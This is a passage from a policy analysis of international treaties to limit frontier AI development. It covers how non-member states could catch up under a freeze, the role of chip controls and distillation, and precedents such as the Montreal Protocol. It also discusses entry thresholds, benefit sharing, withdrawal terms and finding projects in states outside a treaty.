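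The Next Web (2026) reports a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, which is less useful. It compares scores on Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. Like chess ratings, these scores have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. The difference in March 2026 was 39 points, which on a chess-style scale means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

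The Institute for Progress also tried to explain the gap. According to Heffernan, it calculated that American developers had about 16 times as much training compute, which alone would put them 13 months ahead. Chinese laboratories then recover about half of that lead by distilling American models.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a regime stopped its members at the present frontier while an outsider continued. Let R be the members' advantage in training compute. Let G be the factor by which the outsider's effective compute grows each year, counting both additional chips and better algorithms. The outsider reaches the frozen frontier after

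ln(R)/ln(G) years.

An R of 16 and a delay of 13 months imply that G is about 13. That is close to 15, the product of the fivefold yearly growth of frontier training runs and a threefold gain from algorithms. An outsider without access to new foreign chips would grow more slowly.

| Yearly growth of the outsider's effective compute | Assumption | Delay without distillation | Delay if distillation recovers half |
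|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Growth continues as now | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 6-fold | Chips double, algorithms improve threefold | 19 months | 9 months |
| 3-fold | No additional chips, algorithms improve threefold | 30 months | 15 months |

The delay is also the longest members could pause before the outsider caught up. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, argues that stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This range fits the table only if governments close both routes at once.

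### A US-led bloc without China

The closest thing to a US-led bloc is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and computing. It began with a handful of countries and grew quickly. By June 2026 its members included the Netherlands, Germany, India and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Brookings counts 24 signatories, including the EU, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind, but reports complaints that it is non-binding, lacks focus and does not include Canada and Mexico.

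On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026) and to protect ports, power supplies and computer networks. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each signatory keeps its own export rules. Five proposed working groups are to settle the practical details.

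The declaration is meant to keep technology from outsiders, and it doesn't limit what its ten signatories may build. The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, did not sign it, and their absence matters more to that purpose than the ten signatures. Both do take part in Pax Silica, however, and American export law already covers much of what their companies sell.

The declaration refers to "hostile actors" without naming China. According to Tseng, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied the next day that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form "exclusive groupings".

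China's own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, began in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both it and Pax Silica, which seems to have annoyed Washington. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters obtained in August, warned that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that President Xi has also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

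These partners would add little to China's ability to train a frontier model, so an outside coalition against a US-led bloc would in practice be mostly China. They could offer sites, electricity and customers, but hardly any has a large stock of advanced chips. Most of the very large data centres planned outside the United States, China and Europe are in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, and several of these places already belong to Pax Silica.

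China alone still has a lot of computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on Chinese-designed chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At 40% of top speed, it could perform about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which is 280 times the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. China's shortage of chips would therefore gain no time for a bloc that wanted to keep the whole world below that limit.

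The shortage matters at the frontier, where Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Horinger's computers draw about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, at least 1.6 times what a real H100 needs, so China is using more electricity to make up for weaker chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. It also projects that Horinger will grow about 1.6-fold a year, to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If that growth rate is typical, the middle row of the table is slightly optimistic for a China that relies on its own chips.

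A bloc that froze its own development and left the controls as leaky as they were until November 2026 could expect China to catch up in about half a year. With strict controls on chips, rental and distillation, catching up would probably take one and a half to two and a half years. Either way, China would then continue past where the bloc had stopped.

### A US-China agreement without the others

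Trump defended the idea of joint guardrails with China "because there really is no third place", according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. In May he had said that Xi also saw AI as a contest between two countries, with the rest "way behind" (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*).

The record so far supports them. Poleg charts the compute behind the frontier models in an Epoch AI database, and the United States and China account for nearly all of it. A longer list of notable models includes 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean ones from 2025, according to South Korea's science ministry.

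If the United States and China stopped, the strongest outside group would be Europe, Japan and South Korea, perhaps with Taiwan, Britain, India and the Gulf states. According to Brookings, Europe could contribute lithography machines, a large market and the capacity to borrow. Japan could contribute robotics, precision engineering and chip materials. South Korea could contribute memory chips and models that are competitive, though not on a par with the best. All of them could start from open-weight models they have already downloaded, which the United States and China could not take back by agreement.

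How soon such a group could reach the frontier depends on when its data centres open. Noetra, a Japanese consortium with 44 investors, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. The same number of older B200 chips could perform about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so Noetra's cluster should manage at least that. The largest frontier training runs in December 2025 used roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, if they were a thousand times the size of the largest run conducted over the internet. If frontier runs grew fivefold in a year, they would use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

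If the leaders stopped there and Noetra's cluster was running by mid-2028, eighteen months of algorithmic progress, at threefold a year, would have cut the compute needed to match them to about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The cluster could perform that in four and a half months, so a single Japanese project might match the leaders in late 2028, about two years after the halt. Two to four years is a more reasonable estimate for the group, because algorithms would improve more slowly if American and Chinese researchers stopped publishing, and because Noetra intends its chips for robots and factories.

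Politics could lengthen the delay. Brookings estimates that a serious joint effort, even one limited to industrial AI, would cost several hundred billion dollars. Existing European instruments can supply only tens of billions, and every member state must agree to changes in the EU's long-term budget. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from companies. The first should open around mid-2028, but member states are still competing over where the computers will stand.

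Washington could also refuse to sell the group chips. Noetra's whole cluster and much of the hardware of France's Mistral come from Nvidia. But the excluded states include those that make the chips. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle produce processors of Japanese or European design for themselves, and the United States could not punish them without endangering its own supply, so a chip embargo would be much less effective against them than against China.

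These countries are not currently trying to reach the frontier. Brookings advises them to preserve choice and bargaining power, and to use American or Chinese models where that is cheaper. If the United States and China halted development, these countries might reconsider, because they would have a chance to overtake the leaders.

### A middle-power coalition without either leader

Some campaigners want middle powers to found their own treaty against superintelligence, with the United States and China outside it. Neither country would need a coalition, because each can already do on its own what the treaty would forbid, and the members' restraint alone would not delay them.

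The members could delay the excluded states only by withholding supplies. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and TSMC makes nearly all the new chips. If shipments stopped, the United States would still have about 12 million H100-equivalents, enough to keep training at the present scale. Further progress would have to come mostly from algorithms. If effective compute then grew threefold a year instead of 13-fold, a year's progress would take about 2.3 years.

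That effect is substantial, but it overstates the coalition's power. American companies could move chips from serving customers to training, and TSMC and Intel have factories in the United States. The coalition would also need Taiwan, which depends on American military support. Brookings expects Washington to respond to even a modest middle-power project with licence conditions and pressure through security ties. It advises the coalition not to use its supplies as a threat.

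### Joint projects and their rivals

Under some proposals, members would build advanced AI together as well as restrain themselves. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would run the only laboratory in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Member states would stop all other such work through a global moratorium and share the laboratory's benefits.

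Belfield (2025) proposes a narrower project, a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership in which the United States, its allies and their companies would conduct the largest training runs together. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without approved AI regulation. Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or state.

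MAGIC works only if its moratorium covers everyone who could compete with it. Without China, the consortium would be one of two large projects, and its members would have to choose between waiting for safety research and staying ahead. The allied partnership is designed to work with some powers outside it, so it depends more heavily on chip controls and on persuading those powers that the project is not aimed at them.

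The fear that exclusion creates rivals has some historical support. In 1946, the US Congress ended wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain. Within months, the British government decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in 1952. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so they already knew much of what they needed. China built its own space station after American law kept it out of the International Space Station, but it had planned one since 1992, long before that law.

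China's AI organisation, which looks like a response to Pax Silica, is also a mixed case because Beijing proposed it in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed. The middle powers' interest in independent projects is easier to trace to exclusion. Brookings cites the June 2026 US order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models as evidence that depending on the United States is risky.

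An exclusive project is most likely to provoke a rival from a state that fears the result and has the means to compete. China meets both conditions and already has several competing laboratories, so an allied project could speed up its efforts but would hardly be the reason they began. Japan or Germany would gain more from joining the project than from building a rival two to four years behind it, and secure access to the finished models may matter more to them than a share in building them. For the coalition it proposes, Brookings recommends access in proportion to contributions and a supermajority vote so that no single member can block decisions.

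### When outsiders supply one another

Outsiders can help each other without running a joint project. The nuclear precedent is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. From the late 1980s, his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It worked through a trading company in Dubai and ordered parts from a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying some of these parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later.

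Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Libya and Iran were parties. A country outside the treaty had thus become the source for members who were violating it.

In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) saw a more general danger in such trade. Developing countries with different strengths could exchange what they had, such as North Korea's missiles for Pakistan's centrifuges. As the partners learned to make more of the equipment themselves, they would need less from industrial countries, and export controls on those countries' companies would become less effective.

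An AI ring could work similarly, with one state providing electricity and money, another researchers and a third chips. The states could train a single model across their separate national clusters, since dividing a run among eight sites reduces quality only about as much as losing a third of the compute.

The comparison with Khan's network fails for chips. His suppliers could make centrifuge parts with good machine tools, which many countries have. No group of states outside the current supply chain can make extreme ultraviolet machines or the most advanced memory. China, the only likely supplier in a ring of excluded states, cannot meet its own demand, so the members would all be short of chips and have little to offer one another.

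Model weights, by contrast, are easier to spread than the enrichment parts Khan sold. Khan had to deliver thousands of parts to each customer, and Libya never built a working enrichment plant from them. A Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights supplies every outsider at once, free of charge, with no physical shipment for a navy to intercept.

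## Terms of membership: trade penalties, shared benefits, entry thresholds and exit rules

A regime's founders can reduce the number of outsiders by making membership worth more than staying out. They can penalise outsiders, reward members, keep a treaty from taking effect until enough states have joined, and decide how hard it is to leave. AI treaty proposals borrow most of these methods from environmental and arms-control treaties.

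### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* gives the treaty's original rules on trade with countries that had not joined. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from those countries. Later they also had to stop importing products that contained the chemicals.

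A non-member could still make CFCs, but it could no longer sell them to members. This also limited leakage, because a manufacturer could not move to a non-member and sell back to its old market. As amended, UNEP's *Article 4* also requires members to stop selling the chemicals to non-members, starting in 1993 for the first group. A country that made none of its own then had to join or find a supplier among the few remaining non-members.

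Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, count 198 parties, of which 147 have the easier terms for developing countries.

The trade ban was only one reason for this growth. Developing countries got more time to comply; for example, they had until 2015 instead of 2005 to give up the pesticide methyl bromide. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals, and promised it $160 million, or $240 million if China and India joined. Substitutes for CFCs were also becoming available, so the treaty required much less of its members than a halt to frontier AI would.

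Lundberg and colleagues offer some evidence that access to markets mattered. Countries ratified the protocol's later amendments faster if they had signed regional trade agreements, especially ones with clauses on ozone. But these countries had already joined the protocol, so the result does not show how many joined because of the original trade ban.

The protocol's parties had to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible. An AI treaty would face the same problem with software written by a forbidden AI model, because a customs officer could not tell which model wrote it.

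Under the Montreal Protocol, a member country that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical. Members therefore can't keep all their trading rights while ignoring later, stricter rules. An AI treaty that lowered its computing limit as algorithms improved would need a similar rule.

### Why a trade ban needs an entry threshold

The economist Scott Barrett showed in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997) that the threat of a trade ban can keep every country in a treaty, without anyone having to carry it out. But Barrett's model also has a stable outcome in which nobody joins, because the first members would cut themselves off from most of the world. A minimum participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only when enough states have joined, can move countries from that outcome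 to full participation.

A simpler example shows the mechanism. Ten equal countries each gain 1 unit from trading with each of the others. Members may not trade with outsiders, and following the treaty's rules costs each member 3 units. If k countries have already joined, the next one to join gains k trading partners and loses 9 - k, so its net gain is

k - (9 - k) - 3 = 2k - 12.

| Countries already in | Trading partners if it joins | Trading partners if it stays out | Net gain from joining |
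|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | -12 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | -6 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

A country that joined alone would lose 12 units, so no country goes first. If the treaty takes effect only after eight countries have ratified it, the early ones risk nothing. Once it is in force, none of the eight gains by leaving, and the remaining two gain by joining. But if following the rules cost more than 9 units, a country would stay out even if the other nine had joined, whatever the threshold. The cost may be that high for a government that expects AI to bring it lasting military superiority.

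An entry threshold can work without a trade ban. In the standard model of ten states, each gets 9.5 without a treaty and 50 if all cooperate, but a state that stays out while the other nine cooperate gets 81.5. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten have joined, a state that refuses would get 9.5 instead of 81.5, so each state joins. But the threat to abandon the treaty is hard to believe, because if one state refuses, the other nine would each get 41.5 by going ahead without it. The holdout can therefore expect them to rewrite the clause.

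Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, let states choose the participation threshold before deciding whether to join. The states agreed on a threshold that constrained them but left some countries outside. This may explain why minimum participation clauses are common in environmental treaties that fall short of full membership.

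A high entry threshold gives bargaining power to any state whose ratification the treaty still needs. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had to be ratified by countries that produced 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States withdrew its support in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which ratified in 2004 after the European Union backed its entry to the World Trade Organization. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

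To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled, according to UNEP's *Article 16*. If an AI treaty used the same rule but counted compute instead, the United States could block it from taking effect, since it has roughly 70% of the world's AI compute.

Trade penalties can also fail after a treaty has started. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries that differed in fuel demand and climate damage. Depending on these differences, an embargo on free riders could secure a global agreement, prove unnecessary, do nothing or make matters worse. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that trade restrictions strong enough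 to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members may not want to bear the cost, and outsiders may see the restrictions as an excuse to protect local firms.

### Certifying jurisdictions

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules exempt any non-party that the members find to be in full compliance, so it can keep trading with them without joining. Robert Trager and colleagues centred an AI proposal on a similar idea in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023).

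Trager's group proposed an international organisation that would set minimum standards for regulating AI and check whether each jurisdiction had adopted and enforced them. It would certify jurisdictions rather than individual companies, and leave each government to license its own developers. Participating states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to those jurisdictions. Scholefield and colleagues report that Trager's group suggested that regulation begin at 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

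Aviation already works partly this way. The US aviation authority rates how well other governments supervise their airlines. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. Mexico reformed its aviation agency and regained the higher rating in 2023.

Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, but ordinary membership rules are hard to apply to it because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Certification solves this problem because an international body could inspect and certify Taiwan without deciding its status. Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

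The import ban is the weak part of the proposal. It covers products made with AI as well as AI services, so it would face the difficulty that the parties to the Montreal Protocol could not overcome in 1993. It would also be costly to use against a large economy. Mexico had to satisfy the United States because it needed American passengers, but few governments would stop buying American or Chinese goods because either country had failed an inspection. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a certified state could run a military project that no certifier would examine.

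Large outsiders can often obtain exceptions. Shepherd (2014) points out in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* that the Montreal Protocol, the convention on trade in endangered species and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste all restrict trade with non-parties, but in very different ways. The United States has never ratified the Basel Convention but still trades hazardous waste with several members, because the convention lets members make separate agreements with outsiders. An AI treaty with the same exception would give a large non-member little reason to join.

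### Sharing benefits

States may also join for the benefits members receive. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) includes an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI, but the article only commits members to working out the measures together. MIRI researchers have made a more specific proposal, which would give members access to safe AI applications and to the coalition's chips for socially useful work. Poorer members would get technical help and pay less towards monitoring.

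Under the MIRI draft, the members of the governing council fund the regular budget, and at first the only members are the United States and China. Other states would therefore get a monitoring system they could not afford themselves. MIRI expects cost to matter most to small countries, which have little intelligence capacity and would find it expensive to watch many outsiders.

These offers appeal most to countries that could not build a frontier model. Kenya or Peru would give up almost nothing by accepting a limit on training and might gain better hospital software. Such members are still useful to the regime because they can refuse to host an outsider's data centre. Japan or France would give up a possible AI industry of its own and ask for much more in return.

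Anyone can already download capable open-weight models for free, so the access to "safe applications" that founders could offer is valuable mainly if it includes better models, reliable service or the chips to run them. The draft weakens the offer further by letting non-parties rent monitored chips inside member states. Scher and colleagues say members could ban this if necessary. A ban would make joining more attractive, but it would also push outsiders to get their own chips, which inspectors could not see.

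The main objection to sharing is that it spreads capability. If the founders install 10,000 H100s in a new member's territory and that member later expels the inspectors, it could exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Remote access is safer, because the founders keep the chips and can cut off a user. Technical help is harder to take back, because an engineer who has learned to operate a large cluster for medical research can also operate one for a forbidden training run.

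There is evidence that civilian nuclear technology can make weapons programmes more likely, and evidence that it can make them less likely. India used a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. But Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes rarely go on to build weapons, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and give the country more to lose from sanctions. Shared compute could have the same two effects. A member that runs its hospitals and banks on the coalition's chips has a strong reason to stay if leaving would mean losing them.

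### Starting with the United States and China

The MIRI draft relies on the two leading powers to bring in everyone else. It would work in roughly this order:

1. The United States and China agree on the treaty and form its Executive Council, where every decision needs both of them.
2. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member finds and registers its clusters of more than 16 H100s and moves them into facilities that inspectors can monitor.
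3. Members track new AI chips from the factory onwards. They may normally sell chips to one another, but not to non-parties.
4. Other states join to keep their supply of chips, and the founders press reluctant ones with sanctions and visa bans.

Members would be more careful with chipmaking equipment than with chips. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a state could join, build its own chip factories and keep them after leaving. Every transfer of the equipment, even between members, would therefore need the consent of both the United States and China. The two governments could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips.

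The draft assumes that both governments already fear superintelligence enough to stop. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither did in mid-2025, and the governments' statements in the autumn of 2026 suggest that this had not changed. If only one government is convinced, the other can dismiss the proposal as an attempt to slow its progress. Scher and colleagues would therefore start with smaller steps, such as joint declarations, a secure line between officials and advance notice of large training runs. These steps might build trust, but they would not restrict anyone while the two sides negotiated the rest.

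If both powers joined, a minimum participation clause would matter less, because they could deny chips to almost everyone else from the first day. The draft has no such clause and no article on how other states could join later. It leaves open who may apply, whether the founders may refuse them and what terms they would get. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists procedures for amendment, disputes and withdrawal among the treaty's ways of averting conflict, but a state deciding whether to join would also want to know the terms of entry.

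A middle power would join the treaty on unequal terms, at least at first. The two founders, its strongest competitors, can amend the treaty by agreeing with each other, while other members can only recommend changes. Either founder can also veto a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, including one on its own territory, but France or India could not. Scher and colleagues keep the treaty's council small so that it can act quickly, and they expect to add other states with enough power over AI.

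### Starting without them

Under the middle-power proposal, states without a frontier developer would found the treaty first, then use their combined markets to draw in the superpowers. The treaty would take effect when the signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.

The population requirement is the harder one for rich countries to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have over a quarter of world GDP but only about 9% of the world's people. The European Union and India together would meet both requirements without other members. Without India, the rich group would have to recruit several very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

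Once in force, the treaty would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. It would also list forbidden steps in AI research and attach a penalty to each. As a non-member progressed through these steps, all members would jointly escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. Under the proposal, members could invoke a right of self-defence in extreme cases.

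The proposal's supporters expect membership to become more attractive as the group grows, as in the ten-country example. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have to follow. Both would accept an inspection system like the one in the MIRI draft.

A threshold of 20% is low enough for the treaty to start, but probably too low for its penalties to work immediately. In the ten-country example, a ban with only two members costs each of them far more than it costs the outsiders. Hagen and Schneider's model of tariff wars similarly requires a coalition of more than half the world economy. The proposal partly avoids this problem by keeping its harshest penalties for later. Its best early source of pressure would be control over particular supplies, which GDP and population do not measure. For example, the European Union and India would bring in ASML's lithography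 machines but not TSMC's factories.

The United States and China could put pressure on coalition members one at a time. Washington could threaten one member with tariffs, refuse to sell chips to another and cast doubt on its military protection of a third, while offering each a private deal if it left. Under the proposal, members would share the cost of retaliation, but its supporters concede that the first version did not address this kind of pressure. They have suggested heavy penalties for members that defect.

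Lithuania's experience shows that such sharing requires arrangements made in advance. After Lithuania allowed a Taiwanese representative office to open in 2021, its exports to China fell by about 80%. The EU had no instrument ready, and its law allowing joint countermeasures against economic coercion took effect only in December 2023. A new AI coalition would lack the EU's common trade policy, budget and court.

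A few departures would not legally end the treaty. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty stays in force even if its membership falls below the number required for it to take effect, unless the treaty says otherwise. But the remaining members would have to impose costly penalties with less economic weight behind them, and each would have more reason to leave.

Timing is an even greater problem. A superpower that expects to build superintelligence within two to five years might accept almost any temporary loss to get there first. The proposal's supporters recognise that even total economic isolation might not stop it, so they want the treaty in force before either superpower thinks it is that close.

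| | MIRI draft | Middle-power proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | United States and China | Mainly states without a frontier developer |
| When it takes effect | Not specified | At 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population |
| What outsiders lose | AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Trade in AI, then trade in general |
| Main assumption | Both leading powers already fear superintelligence | Members fear it enough to endure retaliation |
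| Likeliest failure | One of the two refuses to join or leaves | The superpowers detach members one by one |

The two designs could be adopted in sequence. Middle powers that had already agreed on export controls would be useful to a later US-China treaty, and their agreement might make both governments more willing to negotiate. But middle powers that expect the superpowers to reach a deal anyway have little reason to risk retaliation first.

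### Leaving

A state's decision to join depends partly on how it could leave. Arms-control treaties usually let a member withdraw, after a period of notice, if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

| Treaty or proposal | Notice | Use of the exit clause |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003 |
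| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 12 months | The United States left in 2020, rejoined, and left again in 2026 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Finke's AI proposal | 4 months | |
| MIRI draft | 12 months, with dismantling | |

The MIRI draft sets the most demanding terms for leaving. During its year of notice, a departing state must move all its clusters of more than 16 H100s and its advanced chipmaking equipment to places that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for this requirement. At the 2025 price they give for H100s, the roughly 12 million H100-equivalents in the United States would be worth about $375 billion.

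The duty is meant to stop a state from using its membership to prepare for a race. It would work against a small member whose chips came from abroad. A superpower that had decided to leave could refuse to dismantle anything and train models during its year of notice. It would also still sit on the two-member council that must approve the dismantling. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences.

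Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal and no dismantling. Finke imagines that China and the NATO countries have accepted a computing limit but some other states have not. One of those states, previously far behind, has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The parties to the agreement need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. Finke sets the notice period at four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

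If the members give notice on the first day of construction, they are free to train when the outsider's data centre opens. If they discover the site a month late, the outsider gets a one-month head start. With a 12-month notice period, the outsider would get an eight-month head start even if the members gave notice on the first day. Under the MIRI draft, the departing members would have no chips left to train on.

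The four-month figure depends on a high compute limit. Finke assumes that a training run at the limit needs about as much compute as one of the largest American data centres contributes to a frontier model today. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could use a much smaller site, which it might already have, so four months would be too long. Finke also notes that the figure would change if construction became faster or if members could reliably monitor or prevent an outsider's chip purchases.

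The disagreement is about more than the number of months. Finke treats withdrawal as the members' protection against outsiders bypassing the agreement, and would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Scher and colleagues think that anyone who builds superintelligence with current methods endangers everybody, so members would gain nothing by joining the race and should stop the outsider instead. Governments that accept this view of the risk have little use for a quick exit, but others may refuse to sign without one.

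A drawback of a short notice period is that each member has a reason to keep staff and data centres ready, because it knows the others could be training again in four months. Finke also proposes that the agreement end after five years unless the parties extend it by two years or accept conditions for relaxing the limit. Developers who expected it to lapse could spend the last year preparing for a rush.

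A state could still try to leave a treaty that has no exit clause. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke suggests that an outsider's chance to overtake the members could be such a change. The argument would be hard to win, because treaty drafters can foresee an outsider catching up, and the International Court of Justice rejected a similar plea from Hungary in 1997. But no court could make a nuclear power keep to a limit on AI while a rival overtook it. North Korea's attempts to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty show how little a treaty's wording can do to hold a state. It suspended its first withdrawal one day before the notice period ended, and in 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

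### Strict rules and wide membership

The stricter a treaty is, the fewer states want to join it. In Nordhaus's model, for example, regions left the club when carbon prices were high. Finke expects governments to accept more intrusion if they believe the danger is great, and points to the inspections that states allowed under nuclear treaties. Most governments don't yet believe that AI poses such a danger.

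For AI, a stricter computing limit also means that more states need to be members. The table shows how many H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, an outsider would need to exceed a given limit in 100 days, and what they would cost at 2025 prices.

| Limit | H100s needed | Approximate cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $90 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $900 million |

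A treaty with a limit of 10^26 FLOP could be fairly effective with a few dozen members, because few other states could gather enough chips to exceed it. Almost any government and many companies could exceed a limit of 10^24, so a treaty with that limit would need nearly the whole world as members or an almost perfect embargo. A founding state might therefore prefer the higher limit, but it permits more dangerous models, and better algorithms make the models it permits more capable every year.

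The Montreal Protocol began with modest obligations and tightened them while countries were still joining. Its first version required only a freeze on some chemicals and a 50% cut in others. In 1990, before China and India joined, the members agreed to phase these chemicals out. Barrett recommends dividing a problem into separate but linked agreements. For AI, these might be one treaty on tracking chips, another on securing model weights and a third on limiting training. States that refused the third could still join the first two and help keep chips and weights from outsiders.

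Both approaches take time. China joined the Montreal Protocol almost four years after governments agreed to it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about sixtyfold over the same length of time, so a training run that had needed 29,000 chips would need fewer than 500.

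## Finding and stopping projects in states that have not joined

Some states will stay outside an AI treaty whatever its terms, and one of them may start a project that the treaty forbids its members to run. The members then have to find the project without its owner's help and decide whether to stop it.

### Inspection needs consent

Treaty members can check on one another because each has agreed to it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would work inside every large data centre, with tamper-proof cameras and with meters on the power and network connections. If the treaty's council ordered an inspection of a suspected hidden site, the host country would have to open it within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Members would promise not to hide anything from one another's satellites. Scher and colleagues expect members to register all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents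 on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They expect registering clusters of 16 to 100 to take up to two years.

A non-party has none of these obligations to the members, because Article 34 requires its consent. The council can ask a non-party for information, but the non-party can refuse. The draft encourages members to look for dangerous projects in non-party states but doesn't oblige them to. Scher and colleagues think an obligation is unnecessary, since any government that feared superintelligence would use its intelligence services to look for such projects anyway.

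A developer in a state that has not joined may operate openly, announcing its data centre and inviting investors. Secrecy becomes worthwhile once members start punishing such projects, so harsher penalties also make the projects harder to find.

### What outsiders can observe

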